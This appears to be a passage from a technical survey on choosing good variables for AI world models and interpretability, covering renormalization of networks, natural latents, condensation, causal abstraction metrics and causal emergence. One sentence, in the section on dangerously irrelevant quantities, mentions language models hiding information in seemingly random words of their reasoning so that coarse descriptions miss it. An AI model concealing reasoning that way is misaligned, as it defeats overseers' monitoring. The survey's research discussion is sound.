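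None of these findings bounds the effect of ignored detail. Greenspan and colleagues plan to build a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for real networks in later work. They expect firm bounds in toy models first and accept that such bounds may weaken in realistic settings. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) goes further and proves that trained, fully connected networks extract the same large-scale features as renormalization applied to their data. However, the proof assumes a particular correspondence between training and renormalization, which a real network may not satisfy.

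Forming blocks also requires knowing which parts are neighbours. In a magnet, position determines this. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the mutual-information criterion to irregular systems by counting the links between parts, but the links must be fixed and form a local structure. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no positions, and swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on using field theory to interpret AI, lists a network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of its data as candidate scales, but leaves open what "local" should mean.

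Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used the network itself to define which neurons are neighbours. They trained small networks with 500 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorize the training examples and only later, quite suddenly, begin to get new ones right. They treated two neurons as strongly coupled if the strength of one greatly changed how strengthening the other affected the training error. They then arranged the neurons in a line with strongly coupled ones close together, merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks, and measured how the couplings changed. From these changes they calculated exponents, which describe how quantities vary near the sudden transition. The results were within 1 to 10 per cent of direct measurements.

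The match is striking, but the geometry behind it is weak. The closest 2.5 per cent of pairs had couplings only 2.1 times as strong as the farthest 2.5 per cent, whereas spins in the Ising row that are not neighbours have no coupling at all. Chen and colleagues found no decline with distance when they shuffled the neurons, but this is not a demanding test, because an ordering chosen to put strongly coupled neurons together would produce some decline even in random couplings. The experiment does not test whether a large language model has a usable geometry of this kind.

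Renormalization might not need neighbours. Kline and Palmer prove that, for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, compressing twice with the information bottleneck is equivalent to compressing once, but more strongly. The quantity b = β/(β − 1) corresponds to the factor by which an ordinary renormalization step stretches lengths. Two steps at β = 3, each with b = 1.5, are equivalent to one step at β = 1.8, with b = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The calculation uses no notion of space, but someone still has to supply the relevance variable, and the proof covers only Gaussian variables.

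Renormalization can work even without a clean separation of scales, which many systems lack. A magnet at a critical point has fluctuations of every size, yet physicists have had some of their greatest successes with the method there, because only a few quantities grow as the description gets coarser. The method is much less useful when many quantities grow, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that a network may need many features even in its coarsest description.

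A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether coarse-graining all the chemical data on a tiger, in scrambled spatial order, would reveal anything about its tissues or only its overall thermodynamics. A magnet is much the same throughout, but a trained network may be more like an animal, which consists of specialized parts. In reply, a co-author of the essay pointed to impurities in metals, where physicists can treat the nearest few individually and average over the distant ones. The co-author hopes to do the same with networks, describing a few messy circuits in full and treating the rest as background. If this works, it would also help with the fainting worker, since the level of detail could be high near whatever someone is asking about and low elsewhere.

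The hardest case for a safety guarantee may be a quantity that physicists call dangerously irrelevant. It shrinks under coarse-graining, yet setting it to zero changes the large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list such features among the ways their programme could fail. They also mention language models that hide information in apparently random words of their written reasoning. A coarse description could easily discard those words as noise.

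## The view that good variables are those different minds would share

Renormalization keeps whatever still matters far away. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis applies a similar idea to minds. Wentworth writes in a set of slides that, in everyday practice, abstraction usually means summarizing the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away, and that one can often choose the chunks so that the summaries are short. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, arrive at roughly the same ones. If this is right, we can test a learned world model by checking whether other good predictors of the same world would also find its variables.

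Two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell accept this but point out that minds seem to converge anyway. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. Separately trained neural networks also develop somewhat similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a condition that would guarantee such agreement, not just make it look likely.

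### Natural latents

They start by dividing the data into parts, such as readings from different places or times. A natural latent is a latent variable that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ,

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

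The other condition, redundancy, is that each part alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions, because distant chunks of the gas each reveal it and share almost no other information.

A smaller example uses three independent fair coin tosses, A, B and C. Let X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). The table lists the errors, in bits, for several candidates.

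| Candidate latent | Information X₁ and X₂ still share once it is known | Uncertainty about it after seeing X₁ | Uncertainty about it after seeing X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (A, B, C) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only A is a natural latent. The pair (A, B) mediates between the two parts, but nobody can read B from X₂. A constant can be read from both parts, but it doesn't explain the bit they share.

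The central theorem is that any latent readable from each part must be a function of any latent that mediates. To see why, let R be the readable latent and M the mediator, and suppose that, given M, R is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, computing R from each would give different values half the time. But both values are R, so they can never differ. The same contradiction arises for any probabilities other than 0 and 1, so M must determine R. In the table, for example, A is a function of (A, B) and of (A, B, C).

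A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest variable that one can read from every part, so two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also derives this uniqueness result for the approximate case.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob. Both assign the same probabilities to the data and divide it into the same two parts, and each has a latent that mediates between those parts. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob happens to use. She can be sure if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows directly from the central theorem. For the "only if", notice that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent has to be a function of both, which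 is the redundancy condition. (The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is a function of anything and would otherwise pass.)

A variable is natural only relative to a set of observations. In the greenhouse, suppose a wristband reports whether the worker is well and a sensor reports whether the heater is on, both without error. Health mediates between the two readings because it is one of them, but knowing the heater's state leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about health, so health is not a natural latent over these instruments. The closest variable to a natural latent is a constant, whose only error is the 0.31 bits of information that heater and health share.

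Suppose a camera pointed at the worker replaces the heater sensor. The wristband and the camera are each right 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The worker's health still mediates between the two readings, and each reading now leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. If another mind predicts the same readings and has a variable that fully explains why they agree, that variable must leave no more than 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the worker's health.

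If both instruments also respond to the heater, health no longer mediates, because the heater is something else they have in common. Health is still translatable. The central theorem requires only that the translated variable be readable from each part and that the other mind's variables mediate. It does not guarantee that an illness only the wristband can detect is translatable, however serious the illness is.

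### What the proofs cover

Exact natural latents exist only when the parts are independent given some quantity on which they always agree, which is rare in practice. The central theorem also covers approximate natural latents, for which the uncertainty that M leaves about R is at most M's mediation error plus R's two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so it is better to treat many tosses as two large batches than as thousands of separate observations.

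The guarantee for Alice and Bob is more fragile, because it also requires them to agree on the data. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an essay by the theory's developers, shows how it can fail when they agree only approximately. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. If the channel works, the output equals the input and the natural latent is the whole message. The natural latent is a constant if the channel is broken, because the output is then noise unrelated to the input. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

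Each of their latents then meets the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. By the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Alice's and Bob's forecasts are only about 50 bits apart, so typical data from one forecast would be about 2⁵⁰ times as likely under it as under the other. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Longer messages can make this mismatch arbitrarily large, so a small divergence alone does not guarantee similar latents.

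The essay's partial repair replaces each agent's latent with one built by randomly redrawing parts of the data given the rest. The two new latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A general version of this bound exists but weakens as the number of parts grows. One reader questioned whether a repair is desirable, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly overturn a researcher's whole picture of the brain. Alice and Bob would also stop disagreeing after using the channel once, since a million matching bits easily outweigh odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1. The example is most troubling for parts of the world they have not yet observed.

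A separate difficulty is that Wentworth and Lorell first worked with a looser definition, which allows a natural latent to contain noise of its own. Such a latent, now called stochastic, must mediate between the two parts, and once either part is known, the other must add no information about the latent. In the coin-toss example, A together with the result of an unrelated toss qualifies, though neither X₁ nor X₂ contains any information about that toss. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives a more everyday example, in which temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither is enough to determine the exact temperature. But if both change at about the same temperature, each is enough to determine whether the actual temperature is above or below that point, and this two-valued variable is a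 natural latent in the strict, deterministic sense.

If a stochastic natural latent satisfies the conditions exactly, it is easy to show that a deterministic one also exists. For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof on 22 August 2025 that there is a deterministic latent with an error at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, which replaced a latent with one redrawn at random from a single part of the data and assumed that this did little harm to redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof and marked it as invalid. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reported some partial results from his and Gillen's attempts to rescue the claim.

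On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. He produced the proof with the help of AI systems and checked it in the proof language Lean. Other contributors have since lowered the constant from 1,771 to 96, shown that it cannot be less than 1.948, and proved versions for more than two observations.

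Even a factor of 96 is large. If two observations share one bit, a constant already has a total error of one bit, so the bound guarantees nothing better unless the stochastic latent's error is below about 0.01 bits. The proof also gives no practical method for finding the deterministic latent.

None of this affects the theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, which uses deterministic latents from the start and never relies on the disputed conversion. In an earlier version of the paper, they proved a weaker guarantee directly for stochastic latents, also without the conversion. Under that guarantee, once Bob's latent is known, the data add no information about Alice's, but Bob's latent need not determine Alice's. The withdrawal removed the reason to think that the stricter definition loses no important cases. The new proof restores that reason, though with a drawback. It doesn't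 solve the problem of tiny mixtures, which also affects deterministic latents.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every part of the data reveals, but most data have more structure than one such variable can capture. Suppose three observations share a bit A, the first two also share a bit D, and each has some private noise. There is no natural latent over all three. The latent can't include D, because the third observation doesn't reveal it, but without D it can't explain why the first two observations share more than A.

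Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with such cases by sorting shared information into several latents. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The sole aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Facts that help with several questions belong in a notebook tagged with all of those questions, because if they were copied into separate notebooks, the clerk would fetch them twice whenever a visitor asked two of the questions at once. Putting everything in one notebook would make the clerk fetch irrelevant pages.

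In the formal version, the questions are variables, the notebooks are latents, and the score of a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents that bear on any of them. A latent with fewer tags contributes only the entropy it adds to those with more. The score is always at least the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions. For X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C), the scores in bits are as follows.

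| Way of filing | Asking for X₁ | Asking for X₂ | Asking for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tagged with both, B and C filed separately | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ and X₂ each filed whole | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The single notebook is good enough for ordinary compression because it stores all three bits without waste. The difference is local relevance, Demski's (2026) term in *Condensation and Relevance* for being able to answer typical questions from small pieces of the information. For example, a reader can usually tell a paper's topic from its title and abstract.

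Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same questions are both perfect, then for any group of those questions, the latents tagged with at least the whole group contain the same information in both. Each condensation may divide that information among its latents differently. In the three-observation example, the latents tagged with at least the first two observations must together contain A and D in both condensations. An approximate version holds for nearly perfect condensations. A natural latent is the special case in which one latent has every tag and the rest contain only private detail.

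A stronger result would give each latent in one model a counterpart in the other. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) outlines when to expect this. Roughly, each latent must be reconstructible from any large enough sample of the observations it affects, and different latents must affect clearly different sets of observations. Many biased dice can satisfy both requirements if each die influences many observations.

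A random walk does not fit this pattern. One can summarize it by the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Someone who cuts the walk at different times gets different positions, and no position in one summary has an exact match in the other. But a few positions from one are enough to make a good guess at a position in the other. Eisenstat wants to know whether something similar holds for the Ising model near its critical temperature. If it does, physicists would know how far two different renormalization schemes have to agree. The question is open, and it matters for this whole view because structure at every scale is common in real systems.

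Some data have no perfect condensation. One example is two independent coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair shares information, yet any two determine the third. Three separate notebooks use three bits to answer a visitor who asks about everything, when two would be enough. Demski adds that the theory leaves out how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, and that the tagging rule is somewhat artificial. If visitors could ask only one question at a time, the best plan would be to write out each answer separately.

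Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, tried the scoring on small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the saving that a perfect choice of features would give. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, did worse. It did better than the autoencoder when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used each of its few permitted features for a single word. Kirchner did not test whether two well-scoring sets of features agree with each other, and it is this agreement that would support shared concepts.

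In the same experiments, no method beat storing each token separately by more than about 0.1 bits on random stretches of web text, and this null result may be more telling. Kirchner had used token positions as the questions, and one fixed position in ordinary text has little in common with another. Grouping the text by phrase or clause might have given a different result. Both condensation and natural latents require whoever applies them to choose this initial division of the data.

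### Objections from senses, scales and evolution

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds converge, it is nearly always because they are alike, not because the world comes with ready-made abstractions. An agent with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while an otherwise identical agent with a black-and-white camera cannot. Goals also affect which concepts are useful. In a game on a grid of six by six pixels, one player might score for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and another for a white rim around a black centre. Only the first will find "top half" a useful idea. A player with enough memory might use no such concept and just learn what to do for every pixel. If the hypothesis has to require similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before minds converge, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

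A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that senses matter less as minds become more capable. Humans cannot see radio waves or infrared light, but found both concepts useful once they had the science to detect them. On this account, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow agents use some of them, while general and highly capable agents need nearly all of them, because the alternatives require enormous amounts of computation or data. The defender accepts that capable agents with different goals should still converge on the same abstractions, and that it would count against the hypothesis if they did not.

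The pixel game is weaker evidence than it first appears. If each pixel starts out black or white independently, the pixels share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. Another commenter suggested putting both players on one board, where each would need the other's concept to predict the other's moves. The game still shows that an agent can depend on variables that no theorem about shared information would pick out. The defender's reply is also risky, because one could explain away almost any failure to converge by saying that the agents were not capable enough.

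A different objection is that physics has no single set of variables for every scale. Ray optics predicts infinitely bright light where rays come to a focus. Wave optics instead predicts fringes there, which ray optics lacks the mathematical tools to describe. Even temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a dilute gas but to something else in a gas of photons. Minds that interact with the world at different scales might therefore have no common ontology to converge on. Today's networks can't settle whether they would, since they learn mostly from photographs, text and measurements that people made at human scales with their own instruments.

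Natural latents do not need a single ontology. We can learn a gas's temperature from a chunk of it whether the chunk contains molecules or photons, and the theorems all allow a world with different natural latents at each scale. The objection is stronger when one theory replaces another. Wentworth and Lorell hope their result will help explain which concepts survive such a change, as when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. But the predictions of those two theories agree only approximately, and tiny mixtures rule out any general guarantee based on approximate agreement.

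*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that minds converge but compares the process to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved much the same shape, because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, since the shark's shape depends on having a backbone. Concepts may work the same way. Treating an apple as one object, with a position and a velocity, replaces roughly 10²⁵ physical details with a handful of numbers, and nearly any learner that has to economize will find this useful. Other concepts may depend on the learner's design or training.

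The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but an almost imperceptible change to a photograph can make the classifier confidently label it a toaster. Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers on copies of an image at several resolutions. To fool these classifiers, an attacker has to make changes that people can understand, such as adding dark outlines and snow to a cloud to turn it into a mountain. The network could thus learn a humanlike concept of a mountain, but it needed an extra constraint to do so.

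These classifiers do not contradict the theorem about Alice and Bob. People and the ordinary classifier make different predictions about the altered pictures, so they never agreed on the data in the sense the theorem requires. That requirement is demanding, because agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of agreement on altered ones. An optimizer will also tend to find the cases where two sets of concepts differ, which would be a serious problem if an AI's concept of human good matched ours only on familiar cases.

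A defender responded that the pressures to predict well and to use little time and memory, which drive convergence, are nearly universal, and that the hypothesis would no longer be strong in the way that matters if minds had to share much more than these pressures. Image classifiers apparently do have to share more to converge. But a classifier only has to get the label right, which it can do without any variable that explains how the parts of a picture fit together. Results from classifiers therefore don't show whether a network that has to predict the whole scene would need the extra constraint.

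## The view that cause and effect fix the right variables

Under the views so far, a good variable is one that predicts or summarizes well. Someone who wants to change an outcome needs more, because a variable can predict it reliably and still be useless for controlling it.

Suppose the greenhouse manager notices that the worker has a 57 per cent chance of being unwell an hour later when the heater is on, compared with 30 per cent when it is off. This difference does not establish that switching the heater off would protect the worker. A worker who is well now has the same 30 per cent chance whether the heater is on (state a) or off (state c). The heater reading predicts illness only because the heater is always on when the worker is already unwell, and an unwell worker tends to stay unwell. The effect of switching the heater off beside an unwell worker is unknown, since that combination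 never occurs.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. Researchers write P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after someone sets X to x, and P(Y | X = x) for the probability after someone observes that X is x. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules with fixed values. Setting X and observing X give the same probabilities if X is the complete state of a system and nothing hidden affects both X and Y. They can differ if X is a partial description, such as the heater reading. On the causal view, a model should contain variables that have dependable effects when someone intervenes on them.

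### Total cholesterol

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, discuss a toy example from Spirtes and Scheines of a variable that fails this requirement. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. Suppose raising LDL causes heart disease and raising HDL does not. A change of diet that adds 20 units to the total is then harmful if it raises LDL but not if it raises HDL, so "set total cholesterol to 220" has no single effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation.

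In a population where the two components always rise and fall together, the total would still predict heart disease well. The problem would appear only when a drug changed one component alone. Eberhardt and Lee see reason to think that this kind of ambiguity led medicine to replace the total with its components.

A closed description can still have this problem. The heater description is closed, but "heater on" covers one state with a 30 per cent chance of illness an hour later and another with a 70 per cent chance, so it is no better than total cholesterol as a cause of illness.

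### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this requirement into a relation between a detailed causal model L and a simpler one H. Two maps connect them. The variable map τ turns values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, and the intervention map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, Geiger and colleagues require that

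$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L_i$ is the detailed model after the intervention and Run gives the values that all the variables end up with. In words, intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. The lumpability condition has the same form, with the passage of time in place of the intervention.

In a widely used version, constructive abstraction, each simple variable stands for its own group of detailed variables, and no detailed variable belongs to two groups. For example, suppose a committee of five passes a proposal if at least three members vote yes. The detailed model contains the five votes and the result, and the simple model replaces the votes with the number of yes votes. Setting this total to three corresponds to ten interventions on the detailed model, one for each set of three yes voters, and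 the proposal passes in all ten. Every other total also gives the same result whoever votes yes, so the simple model is a constructive abstraction. The intervention map leaves out fixing only one member's vote, which has no counterpart in the simple model because the total also depends on the other four votes.

If the chair's vote now counts three times, a proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass. Two people voting yes are enough if one of them is the chair, but three without the chair are not. The number of people voting yes is now ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. The same remedy works here, which is to keep the chair's vote as a separate variable and count only the other four together.

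### Measuring the error

Few simple models are exact, so researchers measure how badly the two routes disagree. Let ν be an intervention on the simple model and μ a detailed intervention that carries it out. The error for this pair is

$$E(\nu,\mu) = D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_\nu),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_\mu))\big)$$

where D is some measure of distance. One can then take the worst case over all pairs or an average.

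Suppose someone keeps using the old rule, that three people voting yes pass a proposal, after the chair gains extra votes. Let the error be 1 when the rule gives the wrong result and 0 when it gives the right one. The rule is wrong for 8 of the 32 possible voting patterns, so the worst-case error is 1. The average error is 13 per cent if one picks a number of yes voters from zero to five at random and then a random pattern with that number, but 25 per cent if one picks at random from all 32 patterns. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compare these two ways of averaging in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They note that both give zero for exactly the same abstractions but can otherwise differ. An average error therefore means little unless one knows how the researchers sampled the interventions.

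AI researchers use the same idea to check explanations of what a neural network computes. They have an advantage over most scientists because they can set any neuron to any value. To calculate one popular measure, interchange intervention accuracy, they copy part of a network's internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. The measure compares only outputs, so even a perfect score does not guarantee that the intermediate steps match. Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on which of several closely related definitions suits which situation.

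### A test on simulated systems

In July 2026 Méloux and colleagues reported a comparison of more than thirty measures of whether a simple explanation is valid. They simulated ten systems that already have an accepted simple explanation. These included gas particles and the gas laws, an agent-based simulation of predators and prey and the standard equations for their numbers, and the transistors of the MOS 6502 processor and the instructions it carries out. For each system they wrote the map between the detailed and simple levels by hand, then made broken versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions under which the explanation holds. A good measure should give the sound version an error of at most 0.10 and the broken versions an error of at least 0.15.

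Measures based on matching outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably separate sound explanations from broken ones. Causal measures did best. The team then designed six harder failures that passive observation cannot detect or that appear only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of them, and only the team's own measure, causal abstraction error, detected all six. This measure averages the mismatch over interventions on several variables at once. It also includes a "faithfulness" test, which adds noise to the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the result changes. Without this test, the measure missed two of the six failures.

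For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from a false one almost every time. More are needed when the false explanation's mistakes are rarer. In one experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) ranked the items in a list, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. Detecting this took about 2.5 times as many interventions as there were items in the list. By the same reasoning, a mistake that affects one case in a million would take millions of interventions to find, unless someone knew which cases to test.

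The result is strong evidence against relying on predictive agreement alone, but weaker evidence for this particular measure, because the same team designed the measure, the systems and the failures. Méloux and colleagues also warn that the measure applies only to a map that somebody has already proposed, and that a sufficiently contrived map may pass. They do not offer a complete account of which valid abstractions are good explanations.

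The faithfulness test may also be too strict in some cases. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes two pairs of inputs, checks whether each pair matches, and reports whether the two answers agree. Four of its neurons only pass signals towards the output, and the simple model has no variable for them. By their definition the model is an exact abstraction of the network, but noise in those four neurons would change the output and so count against the model. The test can therefore count neurons that only pass signals along as influences the model wrongly leaves out.

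### Causal emergence

Causal abstraction separates acceptable simple models from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones. Like closure, it can even allow the trivial model that merges every state into one. The theory of causal emergence, which Erik Hoel and co-authors introduced in 2013, does provide a ranking. Its central claim is that a coarse description can have stronger causes than the fine description beneath it.

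In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of its molecules was not, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

The original theory measured causal strength by effective information. Set the system to each of its n states equally often, and calculate the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that follows:

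$$EI = I(X_t; X_{t+1}), \quad \text{with } P(do(X_t = x)) = \tfrac{1}{n} \text{ for every } x$$

Intervening on a macrostate means setting each of its microstates equally often. The best description is the one with the most effective information, and causal emergence occurs when that description is coarser than the full one.

Hoel's standard example has four states. From any of the first three, the system is equally likely to go next to any of those three, and it never leaves the fourth. Setting each state a quarter of the time makes the next state equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state was set leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty for each of the first three states and none for the fourth, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states gives two macrostates, and the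 system never leaves the one it is in. Setting each macrostate half the time gives 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one, and knowing which was set removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit.

The extra 0.19 bits come from a change in the experiment. Choosing evenly between the two macrostates puts the system in the fourth state half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Keeping the full description but setting the fourth state half the time, and each of the others a sixth of the time, would also give exactly 1 bit. In general, merging states cannot increase the mutual information if the interventions at the two levels match.

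*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) defends an even choice at each level by comparing it to a randomized trial. To learn what a light switch does, one compares "up" with "down" without weighting the two positions by counting atoms. This is a reasonable way to study a switch, but it means that the finding of "stronger causes" at the coarse level partly reflects which experiments one would naturally do there.

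### What maximizing effective information can distort

Eberhardt and Lee object that the even spread over microstates has nothing to do with the system under study. If somebody sets a thermostat to 80 °F, the theory averages the effects of all the molecular arrangements with that temperature, including very uneven ones that no thermostat would produce. If one microstate of a macrostate kills an animal in a cage and another leaves it alive, averaging them implies a half-dead animal. Averaging also gives "set total cholesterol" a definite effect, but only by fixing the mixture of LDL and HDL in advance.

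They also show that the measure can merge states with clearly different effects. One of their examples has three states. The third never changes, and the other two behave as follows.

| State set | First state next | Second state next | Third state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Merging the first two states raises effective information only from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, but under the theory that is enough reason to merge them. Doing so discards the difference between a 20 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of getting permanently stuck in the third state. If the first row is changed to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the two states have equal chances of getting stuck, yet under the theory they should stay separate.

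In another of their examples, which uses a different three-state system, effective information over one step is higher when the first two states are merged than when all three are kept apart. Over two steps, it is higher when all three are kept apart, at 0.0524 bits against 0.0488. The best level of detail for Shalizi and Moore's argon also depended on the time step, but there a longer step made fine detail useless, whereas here it gives the more detailed description the higher score. The merged description is exactly closed, so it is as accurate over two steps as over one.

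Finally, maximizing a single quantity usually selects a single level, but scientists find causes at many levels. Eberhardt and Lee add that effective information measures what a system could do under ideal interventions, and that it is an empirical question whether its surroundings ever act on it that way.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel revised the theory in 2025 to answer some of these objections. The new version starts from two properties of a description, determinism and specificity. Determinism is high when each state nearly fixes the next one, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a score from 0 to 1, which equals the effective information divided by log₂n, where n is the number of states.

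In one example, eight states form two groups of four, and each state is equally likely to move to any state in its own group. The effective information is 1 bit for both the full description and the two-group description, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The new score rises from one third for the full description to 1 for the two groups. Hoel counts this as real causal emergence that the original theory missed.

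The new version also credits many levels at once, each for how much it improves on finer ones. Jansma and Hoel apply this to every possible grouping of a system's states. One of their examples has a source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states. Of its 52 possible groupings, only five add anything, and the obvious grouping into source, cycle and sinks adds the most. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), keeps the aim of finding which levels make an irreducible contribution.

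In the greenhouse, the old and new versions disagree.

| Description | Effective information (bits) | New score |
|---|---|---|
| All three states | 0.148 | 0.093 |
| Worker well or unwell | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Alarm silent or sounding | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Heater on or off | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The original theory keeps all three states, while the new one credits the worker's health with an extra 0.026. This resembles Shalizi and Moore's efficiency ranking, since both divide information by a measure of the description's size. It also has the same weakness of favouring variables that rarely change.

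The revision answers the complaint about a single level, but its answer on the even spread is less convincing. Hoel reports that coarse levels can still score higher when both levels use the frequencies with which the states actually occur. But with those frequencies, merging states cannot add information, so any increase in the score must come from dividing by a smaller number. One could equally call that increase economy rather than causal strength.

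Hoel discarded groupings whose dynamics did not match those of the full description, which should exclude the worst cases of ambiguity. Jansma and Hoel later dropped this check. They say it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data.

Other researchers have tried to repair the original measure instead. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* covers one correction, which requires macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy. This prevents the measure from discarding too much, but someone has to choose the accuracy. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) allows the cause to be coarse while the effect stays fully detailed. It still spreads each macro-intervention evenly over the microstates, so the cholesterol problem remains.

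### Learning causal variables from raw data

Eberhardt and Lee prefer causal feature learning, which Chalupka, Eberhardt and colleagues developed and which needs no assumption about how often anyone sets each state. One chooses an effect, then merges the microstates that, when somebody sets them, give that effect the same probability, or probabilities within a chosen tolerance. In Hoel's four-state case, this merges the first three states and leaves the fourth separate. In the greenhouse, the result depends on which effect one chooses.

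| Effect an hour later | Chance from a | Chance from b | Chance from c | States to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker unwell | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | a and c |
| Heater on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | a and b |
| Alarm silent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | None |

The causal variable is the worker's health if we ask about the worker, and the heater if we ask about the heater. The cause and the effect can also have different levels of detail, which the original theory of causal emergence did not allow. Eberhardt and Lee give the example of a football penalty. A goalkeeper who wants to know only whether the ball will go left or right can use a coarse description of the kick, but predicting the exact spot may require a very precise one.

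This is the most persuasive version of the causal view, because the chosen effect determines the variables and every intervention on them has one result. It does not determine which effects matter. It also requires knowing how probable the effect is after someone sets each microstate, and recordings alone provide these probabilities only if nothing hidden influences both the microstate and the effect. In images or video, the same microstate almost never occurs twice, so a learner has to estimate the probabilities from similar cases.

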